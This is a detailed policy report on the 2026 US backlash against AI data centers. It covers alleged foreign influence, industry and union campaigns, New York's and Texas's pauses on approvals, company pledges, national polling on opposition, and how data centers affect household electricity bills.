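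Public support for data centers fell as people heard more about them, which weakens another explanation for the opposition, that the industry has described the benefits badly. Raw Story's *Trump urges communities to ignore data center complaints* (2026) quotes Trump telling technology companies on July 23, "You have to convince your communities how great these things are." In August he said they could use "a little public relations help." Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was more sympathetic and said people were "understandably asking how they will benefit." Better advertising might have slowed the fall in support, but it can't provide benefits that a town doesn't expect to receive.

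An August survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg center found that 61% of Americans, including 54% of Republicans, opposed a new data center in their community. That undercuts Trump's talk of eager communities, which implies that the protesters are a loud minority. Crowded meetings can mislead because people with a grievance are more likely to attend, but the survey didn't depend on attendance. Unions also fill seats at meetings. In Joliet, Illinois, members sat in the front row with signs reading "vote yes for union jobs."

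### Whether China is behind the protests

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said in May that the opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money." Trump has suggested that opponents are working for people hostile to the United States. Chinese accounts have posted against American data centers, but there is very little evidence that China pays the protesters or has persuaded many people to join them.

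The best evidence of Chinese activity comes from OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026). OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. The operators wrote their requests in Chinese and asked for English comments and comic strips that blamed data centers for higher electricity costs. Accounts posing as Americans then posted the results on X, next to links to genuine news stories.

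Ben Nimmo, who leads threat investigations at OpenAI, saw no signs that the Chinese influence campaign had succeeded. "The debate existed already," he said. OpenAI would benefit if the public thought China had invented the opposition, which makes his assessment more credible. Elon Musk's X found about 200 suspected Chinese accounts posting on AI and energy policy, or 0.1% of the 200,000 suspected influence accounts it had identified, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). Alethea, a company that tracks online influence campaigns, found that Russian outlets were also amplifying the opposition.

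The claims about money are weaker. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who is developing a huge data center in Utah, said his team had used internet addresses to find "two cells" in the state working for China. One, he said, was the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah. The group's tax filing showed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, similar to earlier years, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), an NPR story. A 2024 filing can't rule out later payments, but O'Leary did not answer NPR's questions about his evidence.

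Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas asked the Justice Department to investigate a different set of groups. In a letter published in his office's *Cotton to DOJ* (2026), he cited nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai, and more than $2 billion that foreign-funded charities had reportedly given to American advocacy organizations. Many of these organizations work on several causes, so the total doesn't show how much, if any, paid for protests against data centers. Cotton also acknowledged that Americans had "valid concerns" about energy costs and natural resources.

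Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, examined the main reports alleging foreign influence on the backlash. He has little sympathy for the backlash but judged China's effect on it negligible. He accepts that groups linked to Singham have taken up the issue and helped block projects in one or two places, but many angry residents were also involved there. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR, "We haven't found much." According to the WIRED report *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*, social media analysts at Graphika had not seen large-scale organized influence either.

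### The industry's campaign

In an early industry effort to win support, former senator Kyrsten Sinema, a co-founder of the AI Infrastructure Coalition, urged officials in Chandler, Arizona, to accept a large project, warning that the federal government might otherwise push it through without them. The city council unanimously rejected the project. The White House had undercut Sinema's warning by saying that "local infrastructure decisions remain with states and localities."

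Companies then allied with unions. In March 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), a federation of construction unions. By late April the federation had a labor agreement for OpenAI's Michigan project and a training program with Microsoft, according to NABTU (2026). Meta formed its own partnership with the federation in August (Hutchinson, 2026), as public opinion of data centers soured. The companies gained trained workers and more persuasive advocates, since union members often speak at council meetings, where executives rarely do.

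Build American AI opened a campaign at the end of August with about $50 million for advertising, research and local organizing, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The group said the country could lead in AI while protecting families and the environment. One of its posts read, "Data centers are not evil." It also launched a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums, to support friendly candidates and oppose others.

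Build American AI does not have to name its donors (Ecarma, 2026, *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers*), which is awkward for a group promoting an industry whose allies accuse opponents of taking hidden money. The group belongs to a network that includes Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs candidates favorable to AI, and two partner committees, one for each party.

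Build American AI also praised states with different policies. Georgia offers data centers tax exemptions, whereas Abbott wants to end the tax break in Texas and make companies pay for their own infrastructure. The group told Axios that Abbott had struck the right balance, at a time when even the industry's advocates were promoting data centers partly by promising tougher terms for the companies.

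Other supporters focused on preventing bans. When New York imposed its moratorium in July, the New York Building Congress, a construction industry group, called it "the wrong tool for a real-world problem" in its *Statement on New York State Imposing a Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). In October, OpenAI, the investment firm Blackstone and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank formed a lobbying group, the American Infrastructure Alliance, whose first task was to stop states from blocking AI data centers (Cawley, 2026, *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group*). Two weeks later, a coalition of building trades unions and businesses was promoting what it called "common-sense" regulation, Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response To Data Centers* reported.

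The industry still lost local votes in November. Build American AI had already planned to expand its campaign as state legislatures prepared bills for 2027. Legislators may be easier to persuade than voters, particularly where construction unions are strong.

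## The case for building only on set terms

Four governors hold much the same view, that companies may build data centers if they pay for the power and water they need and follow rules that the state writes. Three are Democrats: Kathy Hochul of New York, Mikie Sherrill of New Jersey and Wes Moore of Maryland. The fourth, Governor Abbott, worked for years to make Texas the center of data center construction, but in June 2026 he asked legislators to regulate the industry in their 2027 session. FOX 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance* describes this reversal. In August he paused grid approvals. Representative Khanna's data center bill of rights and Representative Pallone's "guardrails" reflect the same position, as do the public promises of several large technology companies.

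These politicians disagree about whether construction should wait for the rules. Hochul stopped state permits first. Moore proposed rules in September but no pause (Willis and Wintrode, 2026, *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan*). If a state keeps issuing permits while it drafts rules, it may be unable to apply those rules to the projects it approves in the meantime, because new rules often exempt existing buildings.

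### New York's pause on state permits

Under Executive Order 62, which Hochul signed on July 14, the Department of Environmental Conservation must hold applications from data centers that use, or could use, at least 50 MW. The hold lasts until the Department of Public Service finishes a statewide study of data centers' effects on energy demand, water, air, noise and disadvantaged communities. The public can comment on the study and speak at a hearing. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), by May developers had asked to connect nearly 12 GW of data centers to the state's grid, and more than 8 GW of that had joined the queue in 2025.

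New York's order is narrower than Izaguirre (2026) suggests in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*, which says the state "blocked the construction of any new large data centers." The order exempts applications that the department had already declared complete, along with facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. It doesn't affect local permits, so a town can still hold its rezoning vote during the pause. A project that needs no discretionary state permit can go ahead, and a developer could stay below the order's size threshold by proposing a 49 MW facility.

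Hochul's office says the pause will last up to a year, but the order sets no such limit, according to Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). If the agencies fall behind on the study, the pause will continue.

Hochul also told the agencies to consider how data centers should pay for the grid. Companies might have to contribute capital upfront, cut their demand when power is short, help finance new clean energy and pay into an insurance pool. The pool is meant to protect a utility's other customers from being left with the debt if the utility builds lines and power plants for a campus that closes early or never opens. She was also discussing with legislators how to end sales tax breaks and other subsidies for data centers, the Rockland County Business Journal reported.

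### The legislature's stricter bill

New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act in early June, which would stop permits for data centers of 20 MW or more for one year.

The bill was a compromise. State Senator Liz Krueger and Assemblymember Anna Kelles had proposed a three-year pause, which environmental groups supported. The Assembly speaker, Carl Heastie, told reporters that the final version combined several bills, according to WAMC's *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026).

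The New York bill's permanent requirements matter more than the lower threshold for the pause. Data centers would eventually have to run mostly on renewable energy, and their builders would have to pay prevailing wages, train apprentices and use American iron and steel. Any new data center of 20 MW or more would have to fund a program for its host community covering home energy upgrades, local infrastructure and water protection, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Residents would be told a project's expected energy use, water use and tax incentives in a notice before its hearing, which would answer much of the complaint about secrecy.

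Hochul's order leaves most of this to agencies, and a later governor could revoke it on their own. If the bill is signed, repealing it would take another act of the legislature.

The bill is easier on developers in one respect. It exempts projects that began construction before it takes effect, while the order protects only those whose state applications were already complete.

Hochul's staff said she chose an executive order because it was faster and that she would keep working with legislators, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026). The Rockland County Business Journal expected her to veto the bill. After her re-election in November, the climate coalition NY Renews asked supporters to write to her before the end of the year (*Gov Hochul*, 2026). The bill had still not reached her desk on December 2, when its Senate sponsor, State Senator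 Kristen Gonzalez, spoke at a rally (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, 2026).

### What Texas paused

On August 3 Abbott told state regulators and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, to audit every data center seeking a connection "before any additional data centers are approved to move forward" (quoted in Jones Day, *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban*, 2026).

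ERCOT is starting with "Batch Zero," a group of about 300 projects it had already assembled for study, 90% of them data centers. Each developer must show that it controls its site and has ordered specialized equipment, and must commit $50,000 per megawatt. For a campus the size of the one in Port Washington, that would be $175 million, or a little over 1% of the construction cost. ERCOT will visit some of the sites and drop any project that fails the audit or whose developer doesn't respond, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

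The grid operator has a good reason to audit its queue of large users. The queue has passed 470 GW, several times what all the data centers in the United States draw from the grid, so much of that demand must be speculative. Developers with land, money and equipment also gain from an audit that removes rivals who have none of these.

This may be why industry leaders praised the audit when it still lacked key details (Cobler, 2026, *Texas’ data center audit lacks specifics amid industry support*). Companies including Skybox Datacenters and the bitcoin miner Mara committed to Abbott's terms within a week or so (Patel, 2026, *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*).

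Abbott's pause is mild. An ERCOT official said ERCOT had planned a similar check over the following months and was only doing it earlier. Regulators then let ERCOT keep processing large projects during the audit, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* says the delay applied to projects of 75 MW and above and that the Batch Zero study results were still due on April 9, 2027.

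Many other projects fall outside the directive, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). For example, Meta is building a data center in El Paso, which ERCOT's grid doesn't reach.

The audit could still produce information that Texas has struggled to get. In April the state asked data center operators how much water and power they used, and only 28 companies answered. ERCOT is now asking about water use and efforts to reduce the effects on neighbors, and companies that want a grid connection have more reason to reply. ERCOT hoped to file its reports by December 10. Hinojosa, then running against Abbott for governor, called the audit a late response to voters' concerns and said Abbott could have called a special legislative session to protect Texans.

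### Maine's veto and the other states

Maine came close to acting before New York. Its legislature passed an 18-month moratorium on large data centers, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April (Casper, 2026, *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*). Mills was open to a pause in principle but wanted an exemption for a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, where many people hoped it would replace lost jobs. Her veto illustrates a difficulty with statewide pauses, which also stop projects that a town wants.

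Data Center Watch (2026), in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, counted 14 state legislatures with bills to restrict new data centers. Other states have limited tax breaks for data centers without restricting construction. Illinois halted new tax-incentive agreements, and Arizona paused new sales tax breaks for three years. These breaks are valuable because servers are expensive. At Arizona's state rate of 5.6%, exempting $1 billion of equipment costs the treasury $56 million. But companies generally keep the tax breaks they already have, so halting new ones saves little money at first.

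In Florida, Governor DeSantis pushed to let local governments refuse large data centers. His December 2025 proposal would also have stopped utilities from charging residents for the cost of serving those centers. In Texas, Attorney General Ken Paxton, then running for the US Senate, called for a ban on AI data centers in rural areas and an end to the state's tax incentives.

The advocacy release *Governor Hochul* (readMedia, 2026) describes three laws that Sherrill signed in July. One creates a separate process for setting data centers' electricity rates, and the other two limit what utilities can earn or build at customers' expense. She has also proposed that data centers report their energy and water use, according to Newsroom America.

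In September the board of supervisors in Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to stop taking new data center applications, according to a headline carried alongside DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Loudoun has more experience of data centers than almost anywhere and collects a great deal of tax revenue from them, so the vote is hard to attribute to fear of the unfamiliar.

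### What the companies and the White House promised

In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers. It also said it would replenish more water than they use and stop asking towns for property tax reductions. On March 4 seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They agreed to build, bring or buy the new power their data centers need, and to pay for the grid upgrades even if they don't use the electricity.

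Jones Day describes the White House pledge, and similar ones in some states, as nonbinding. A household whose bill rises can't sue Google for breaking the pledge. The president can't easily enforce it either, because states regulate what utilities charge customers. The promise becomes binding when a state commission writes it into a large-load tariff or a utility puts it in a contract.

The promise is also vague about what counts as paying. A company can cover the whole cost of its own substation while its demand raises the price of power for everyone in the region. Whether it has paid its own way depends on which costs regulators count. The promise about water has a similar gap. A company that restores a wetland may return as much water as it takes, but a farmer whose well has dropped needs that water returned to the same aquifer in the same summer.

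Pledges have some use, because a council member can read Microsoft's statement aloud at a hearing and ask why the company wants a tax abatement, or ask a rival developer why it won't match the offer. But rules also cover the developers that never signed a pledge, which build many of the campuses, and any tenants that join later.

### Community benefits agreements

A community benefits agreement is a contract, so it can bind a developer in a way that a pledge can't. To do that well, it has to name a penalty, bind whoever buys the site and give someone the right to sue. A promise to "support local schools" is nearly impossible to enforce, unlike a promise to pay a school district $2 million every July.

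A town has the most bargaining power before it votes on the rezoning, and very little afterward. Small towns also negotiate against companies that do this all the time. To help them, Hochul ordered a Community Investment Framework to guide New York localities through negotiations over local hiring, infrastructure, wages and public reporting, and the state has since published an outline of it (Hodgson Russ' *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline*). In New Jersey, Sherrill's plan also aims to help, by calling for statewide standards for the agreements.

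New York's framework is guidance, so a developer can refuse to offer anything and a desperate town can agree to that. The legislature's bill would make the payments compulsory for large data centers. A compulsory minimum would protect the weakest towns best, because developers couldn't push a town below it by threatening to build in another.

### Whether a pause drives investment away

Trump criticized Hochul's order as harmful to the national economy. The law firm Cuddy & Feder wrote that the legislature's bill would impose "several significant headwinds" on data center development in New York. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) put the value of the halted development at $10 billion.

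Some of that $10 billion will probably go elsewhere, because a year is a long time in this industry. Still, the total is less than Vantage planned to spend on its one campus in Wisconsin. New York has few data centers, so it is risking much less than Virginia or Texas would, and most of what it is risking is investment it doesn't have yet. In return, it would get rules that apply to the 12 GW waiting in its queue.

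An open-ended pause may deter investors more than strict rules do. A company can calculate what a grid contribution or a wage requirement will cost and decide whether the site is still worth it, but not while the rules are unwritten and the pause has no fixed end. Hochul's order is worse for developers in this respect than its supporters admit, and she could fix the problem by setting a deadline.

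Hochul's supporters sometimes point out that companies in Texas accepted Abbott's terms instead of leaving. This is weak evidence that companies would stay under tough terms, because Abbott's terms may not be tough. Companies might respond very differently if they were required to run mostly on renewable energy.

Competition between states also weakens their bargaining position with developers. If only Arizona ends its tax break, a developer can threaten to build in Nevada. That threat loses force as more states end their tax breaks, which legislators in many states were considering in 2026, according to Kasia Tarczynska of the research group Good Jobs First, quoted in WXXI News' *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026).

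### Whether terms make harm acceptable

Opponents of data centers worry instead that the terms will be an excuse to build. Eric Weltman, an organizer quoted in Food & Water Watch's *NY State Legislators and Advocates Demand AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026), said "We know enough about data centers" to be certain of the threat. If he is right, a study mostly delays approval by a year. Once a state has published standards, a developer that meets them can portray any town that still refuses as unreasonable.

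Governors can reply that meeting the state's standards needn't entitle anyone to build. New York's order leaves local zoning votes alone, and DeSantis wanted to strengthen them. Governors can also argue that the places least able to bargain need state rules most. Data centers will go somewhere, as Ken Winston of the Nebraska Sierra Club conceded, and if towns with good lawyers and angry residents refuse them, developers will go to places with less money and bargaining power.

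This reply works for costs that a company can cover, such as a substation or a road, but much less well for harms that money doesn't undo. A new park doesn't help a child whose asthma gets worse because of gas turbines, which is roughly what the NAACP means by "Jobs cannot justify harm." To address those harms, a state has to limit pollution and water use and turn down any project that can't meet the limits, however much its developer offers to pay.

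## How many Americans are opposed, and to what

The claim that over 70% of Americans oppose AI data centers comes from a March 2026 Gallup poll of 1,000 adults, which asked about building one locally. The figure is about right for local construction if people have to choose between support and opposition, and opposition has grown since March. But it is too high for opposition to data centers anywhere in the country, which Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) put at 53% in April.

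### What Gallup asked

*Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a Gallup poll that asked people whether they would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area to support" AI technology in the United States. Of those polled, 48% were strongly opposed and 23% somewhat opposed, while 7% were strongly in favor and 20% somewhat in favor.

Gallup has asked a similar question about nuclear power plants since 2001. In the same March survey, 53% opposed having one in their area. The highest share Gallup has recorded is 63%, still below the share opposed to a local data center.

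The phrase "in your area" doesn't specify a distance, and opposition is somewhat higher for closer sites. In April, Change Research found that 65% of registered voters opposed a data center in their local area and 73% or 74% opposed one on property near their home.

In April, Gallup asked a separate group to explain their views in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned data centers' use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Pollution, including noise, was mentioned by 16%. According to Semafor's *Data centers are wildly unpopular poll shows*, 22% mentioned quality of life. About one in five mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining reasons concerned AI. Among supporters, 55% mentioned jobs and 13% mentioned tax revenue.

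People are much more likely to say they worry about electricity prices when a pollster brings them up. In December 2025, 65% of voters told Change Research they were "very concerned" about what data centers would do to energy prices, and another 23% were somewhat concerned. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in June 2026 found 77% worried about electricity costs, according to Traders Union's *U.S. voters show resistance to AI data center expansion, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds*. Both results are compatible with Gallup's, because most people dislike the thought of a higher bill even though it isn't the first objection they think of.

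Secrecy, a common complaint at town meetings, was not among the main reasons Gallup reported. But Loren Smith, a 72-year-old Republican in South Bend, Indiana, who took part in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, told Volcovici and Lange that politicians were "being very secretive" about the tax breaks they offered. People may care more about secrecy once they have a specific project to ask about.

### Why another poll found only 49%

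The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March, a period that overlapped with Gallup's poll. It found that 49% opposed new data centers in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026).

The 22-point gap is probably mainly because Annenberg let people answer "neither" and Gallup didn't. Among people who took a side, 72% were opposed in Gallup's poll (71 of every 98) and 70% in Annenberg's (49 of every 70).

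This comparison assumes that neutral people would split like everyone else if they had to choose, but they may lean further toward opposition. Gallup found 22 points more opposition than Annenberg but only six points more support. If the two polls reached similar people, nearly four in five of those who would have said "neither" opposed a data center when they didn't have that option.

Gallup's question mentioned AI and Annenberg's did not, but that probably made little difference. Change Research gave voters two versions of its question in April. Opposition to building data centers nationally was 55% in the version that mentioned AI and 51% in the one that did not, and the answers about local construction hardly differed.

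In Gallup's poll, 48% were *strongly* opposed, compared with only 31% in Annenberg's. The neutral option doesn't easily explain this gap, because people without a firm view could have told Gallup they were "somewhat" opposed. In March, opponents clearly outnumbered supporters by more than two to one, but it was much less clear how strongly they felt. That matters for a protest movement, because people who say they are opposed only when a pollster insists on an answer are unlikely to attend a planning commission meeting.

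In June the University of Virginia's National Security Institute asked more than 3,200 adults a question very similar to Gallup's, but let them answer "no opinion." Its *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) found 65% opposed and fewer than one in five in favor. Even with the "no opinion" option, 45% of respondents were strongly opposed.

### How quickly opposition grew

Annenberg repeated its question between June 16 and July 19. Opposition had risen to 61%, support had fallen to 14%, and 25% chose neither, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Excluding those who chose neither, 81% were opposed (61 out of 75). Opposition had almost certainly risen since Gallup's poll, although comparing Gallup's headline figure of 71% with Annenberg's 61% could suggest that it had fallen.

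The increase is unusually well supported because Annenberg interviewed most of the same people twice. Opposition rose by 12.5 points among the 1,241 people who took part both times (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), so a different mix of respondents can't explain the increase. The national rallies on July 18 can't explain it either, because about half of the summer interviews were finished by June 28.

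Opposition had been growing for at least a year before that. In March 2025, a Change Research poll found that voters supported building data centers in their local area by 51% to 26%. By December they opposed it by 52% to 36%, and by April 2026 only about a quarter were in favor. A September 2025 poll cited in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (Goldman, 2025) found that 44% would welcome a data center nearby.

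Pew Research Center asked about specific effects instead. Between January and August 2026, the share of adults who said data centers were mostly bad for the quality of life nearby rose from 30% to 49% (Kennedy 2026, *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*). The share who said they were mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% to 54%, and for home energy costs from 38% to 50%. Far fewer said they were mostly bad for local jobs (24%) or tax revenue (21%), though both figures had also risen. Many opponents apparently accept that a data center might benefit a town but still don't want one.

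People who had heard more about data centers were more critical of them. In January, 67% of those who had heard a lot called them mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative* (2026). The information may not have changed their minds, since people who already dislike data centers may read more about them. However, most Americans told CBS News in June that they didn't know a lot about data centers, and *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reported that this unfamiliarity added to their unease.

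Later polls found even more opposition. A Decision Desk poll found 69% opposed to data centers near their homes, and a mid-August poll for Heatmap Pro found 75% of registered voters opposed, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). Only 4% in the Heatmap poll would strongly support one, down from 13% a year earlier.

In October, half of Americans opposed a data center within three miles of their home, up from 28% in January, according to Politico's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026). The same month, *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (Cawley, 2026) reported that nearly two-thirds opposed new facilities. In the newest survey, taken November 15 to 17, after the midterms, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* found 57% of likely voters opposed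 and 35% in favor. That is lower than Heatmap's 75%, but Rasmussen had found 52% opposed in June, so opposition was still growing by its own measure.

### The polls that found less opposition

Some of these differences remain when people who took neither side are left out. The clearest exception to the general pattern is a May survey of 6,872 registered voters by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies. It found 38% in favor of a data center near their home and 34% opposed, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). In July, Politico's poll found 24% in favor and 41% opposed, BTW Media reported.

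| Poll of opinion on a local data center | Date | Oppose | Support | Opposed, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research | March 2025 | 26% | 51% | 34% |
| Change Research | December 2025 | 52% | 36% | 59% |
| Politico, in BTW Media | January 2026 | 28% | 37% | 43% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| Gallup | March 2026 | 71% | 27% | 72% |
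| Change Research | April 2026 | 65% | 25–26% | about 72% |
| Milltown Partners, in Axios | May 2026 | 34% | 38% | 47% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | 61% | 14% | 81% |
| Politico, in BTW Media | July 2026 | 41% | 24% | 63% |
| Rasmussen Reports | November 2026 | 57% | 35% | 62% |

Gallup, Annenberg and Change Research got nearly the same result in the spring with different questions and samples, which is good evidence that around 70% of people with a view were opposed. Rasmussen's lower figure may be partly due to the wording of its question. In June, Rasmussen began the question by telling people that the industry was building data centers "needed to meet the demand" for AI, which makes them sound necessary (Rasmussen Reports, *Questions*, 2026).

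The Milltown and Politico results are harder to explain. Milltown recruited people from online panels and surveyed extra voters in five states with data center projects, but neither choice would obviously produce more favorable answers. Politico's three-mile limit should, if anything, have increased opposition. Still, opposition rose in Politico's poll, as it did in the others. Between January and July, opponents went from a minority to a clear majority of those with a view.

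### Who is opposed

Majorities in both parties oppose local data centers, though Democrats feel more strongly. Gallup found 56% of Democrats strongly opposed, compared with 48% of independents and 39% of Republicans. In Annenberg's summer survey, 69% of Democrats, 53% of independents and 54% of Republicans were opposed.

Much of that difference disappears when the two polls are compared on strong opposition alone. In Annenberg's poll, 54% of Democrats, 41% of independents and 36% of Republicans were strongly opposed, the same order as in Gallup's. Annenberg also counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it, which left only 157 independents, too few to measure their views to within about ten points.

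Opposition rose at least as fast among Republicans as among Democrats, by 15 points compared with 12 between Annenberg's two surveys. The July Politico poll described in Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* found only 33% of Trump voters opposed, but in Heatmap's August poll, Republican opponents outnumbered Republican supporters by 43 points. By October, 47% of Americans told Politico they would be more likely to support a Democrat who opposed a local data center, and 36% said the same about a Republican who did.

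Gallup found no meaningful difference in total opposition by age, while Annenberg's summer survey found 70% of adults under 30 opposed, compared with 57% of those 65 and older. The neutral option doesn't explain this, because in Annenberg's spring survey 85% of young adults who took a side were opposed, compared with 55% of the oldest group. Annenberg's result is more convincing because the gap appeared in both surveys, although many of the same people took part both times. The University of Virginia poll also found particularly intense opposition among young adults. Gallup could easily have missed the gap, because a sample of 1,000 includes few people under 30.

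In Gallup's poll, opposition was higher in the Midwest (76%) and South (75%) than in the East (68%) and West (63%). State polls don't show such a clear pattern. Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* reports opposition of 55% to 27% in Ohio and 47% to 24% in California, nearly the same split among those with an opinion. A Maine poll found 72% opposed. Gallup found no meaningful difference between urban and rural residents, or by income, race or education. Strong opposition was more common among women (55%) than men (43%).

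Using AI seems to make no difference to whether people oppose data centers. In Annenberg's survey, 60% of heavy AI users, 60% of light users and 64% of people who had not used AI in the past month were opposed. Heavy users were much more hopeful about AI itself, with 29% expecting it to harm the country over the next ten years, compared with 54% of nonusers.

### Opposition here and opposition everywhere

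Gallup's description of the public's attitude as "not in my backyard" fit 2025 better than 2026. In March 2025, 26% of voters told Change Research they opposed a data center in their local area, but only 14% opposed building them across the United States. By April 2026, the figures were 65% and 53%. If nearly everyone who opposes data centers nationally also opposes a local one, the share of local opponents who also oppose them nationally rose from about half to about four in five.

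Americans also gave negative answers to other questions about data centers nationwide. In the June Reuters/Ipsos poll, 64% opposed the rapid pace of construction, while 57% opposed a data center in their own community. In an Economist/YouGov poll from the turn of June, those who thought new data centers were bad for the country outnumbered those who thought they were good by 26 points, according to The Common Sense's *Americans Divided On New Data Centers* (2026).

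A temporary national halt is also popular. In Milltown's survey, 49% supported a moratorium on new data centers and 16% opposed it, even though respondents were slightly more likely to support a local data center than to oppose one. Heatmap reported that a majority supported a nationwide halt.

Support for stopping construction looks weaker when a poll offers rules as an alternative. In July, Morning Consult surveyed 2,202 registered voters for ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) reported that 71% wanted "stronger rules or limits on construction." That figure, which is unrelated to Gallup's 71%, combines 29% who wanted communities to limit construction with 42% who thought data centers brought benefits but needed stricter rules. Another 14% wanted communities to support data centers. Together, the 42% and the 14% make 56%, so it would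 be just as accurate to report that most voters see benefits in data centers.

In several polls, opposition to data centers was lower when they came with conditions. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates AI regulation, found in June that 57% of likely voters would keep out a data center with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% would if it came with safety guardrails (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026)). In Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026), supporters of data centers that run on clean energy outnumbered opponents by 25 points. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported in October that support for statewide moratoriums weakened if companies committed to paying for electricity and reducing local harm.

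Each advocacy group found that its own preferred condition worked, which suggests that voters may respond to almost any reassurance. A pollster can also ask people to assume that the rules exist and the power is clean, but residents at a real hearing have to decide whether to believe the developer. A 19-point fall in a survey is therefore probably close to the most that a promise could achieve.

Money might persuade some people to support a local data center. The University of Virginia researchers asked everyone who didn't already support one how large a one-time tax rebate they would need to do so. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% would accept only a payment above $1 million, and some would not accept any amount. The researchers estimated that paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. That is 1.6% of what Vantage planned to spend in Port Washington,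 so a developer could conceivably afford it. In October, Trump began urging developers to pay communities a "dividend." But the survey question was hypothetical, and about half of the non-supporters would still say no to $10,000.

### How much of it is about AI

The same University of Virginia institute ran a randomized experiment comparing reactions to data centers, warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. It concluded in its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) that people weighed the pros and cons of the other facilities individually but used data centers to judge the AI industry as a whole. Concern about AI's effect on the environment also grew over the year to September, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

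Axios drew a similar conclusion from the Milltown poll, in which only 8% of opponents knew of a data center near their home. That figure is weak evidence because Axios didn't give the share of supporters who knew of one, so readers can't tell whether the two groups differ. The question also covered existing data centers, while most of the protests are about proposed ones. Pew's finding is better evidence that opposition doesn't depend on living nearby, because people near an existing or planned site had much the same views as everyone else.

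Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points over four months in 2026, but growing hostility to AI can't explain the increase. Over the same four months, Annenberg found that the share of Americans who expected AI to harm the country went from 42% in the spring to 39% in the summer, a difference too small to be meaningful. Demand for regulation barely changed. Dislike of AI may help explain why many people were ready to oppose a data center, but the increase came from something about the buildings or the news about them.

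## Whether data centers raise household power bills

Data centers have raised household power bills in PJM, the power market that covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM's newest auction set charges that start in June 2028, and data centers account for up to about $9 a month of those charges on a typical bill. Nationally, data centers don't seem to have raised household bills before 2025 and may have lowered them slightly.

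A new data center pushes up the price of power for other customers when supply is short, but it also helps pay for lines and plants that they would otherwise pay for alone. Which effect on their bills is larger depends mostly on how much spare capacity the grid has.

### How one customer changes another's bill

In much of the country, grid operators buy electricity through auctions. They start with the cheapest power plants, and every plant they use receives the price of the most expensive one needed. Suppose customers use 50,000 MW for an hour and the most expensive plant needed charges $40 per megawatt-hour. If data centers add 2,000 MW, the operator may have to use a plant that charges $50. The data centers pay $100,000 for that hour. Everyone else pays $10 more for each of 50,000 megawatt-hours, or $500,000 more in total, and that money goes to the owners of plants that were already running.

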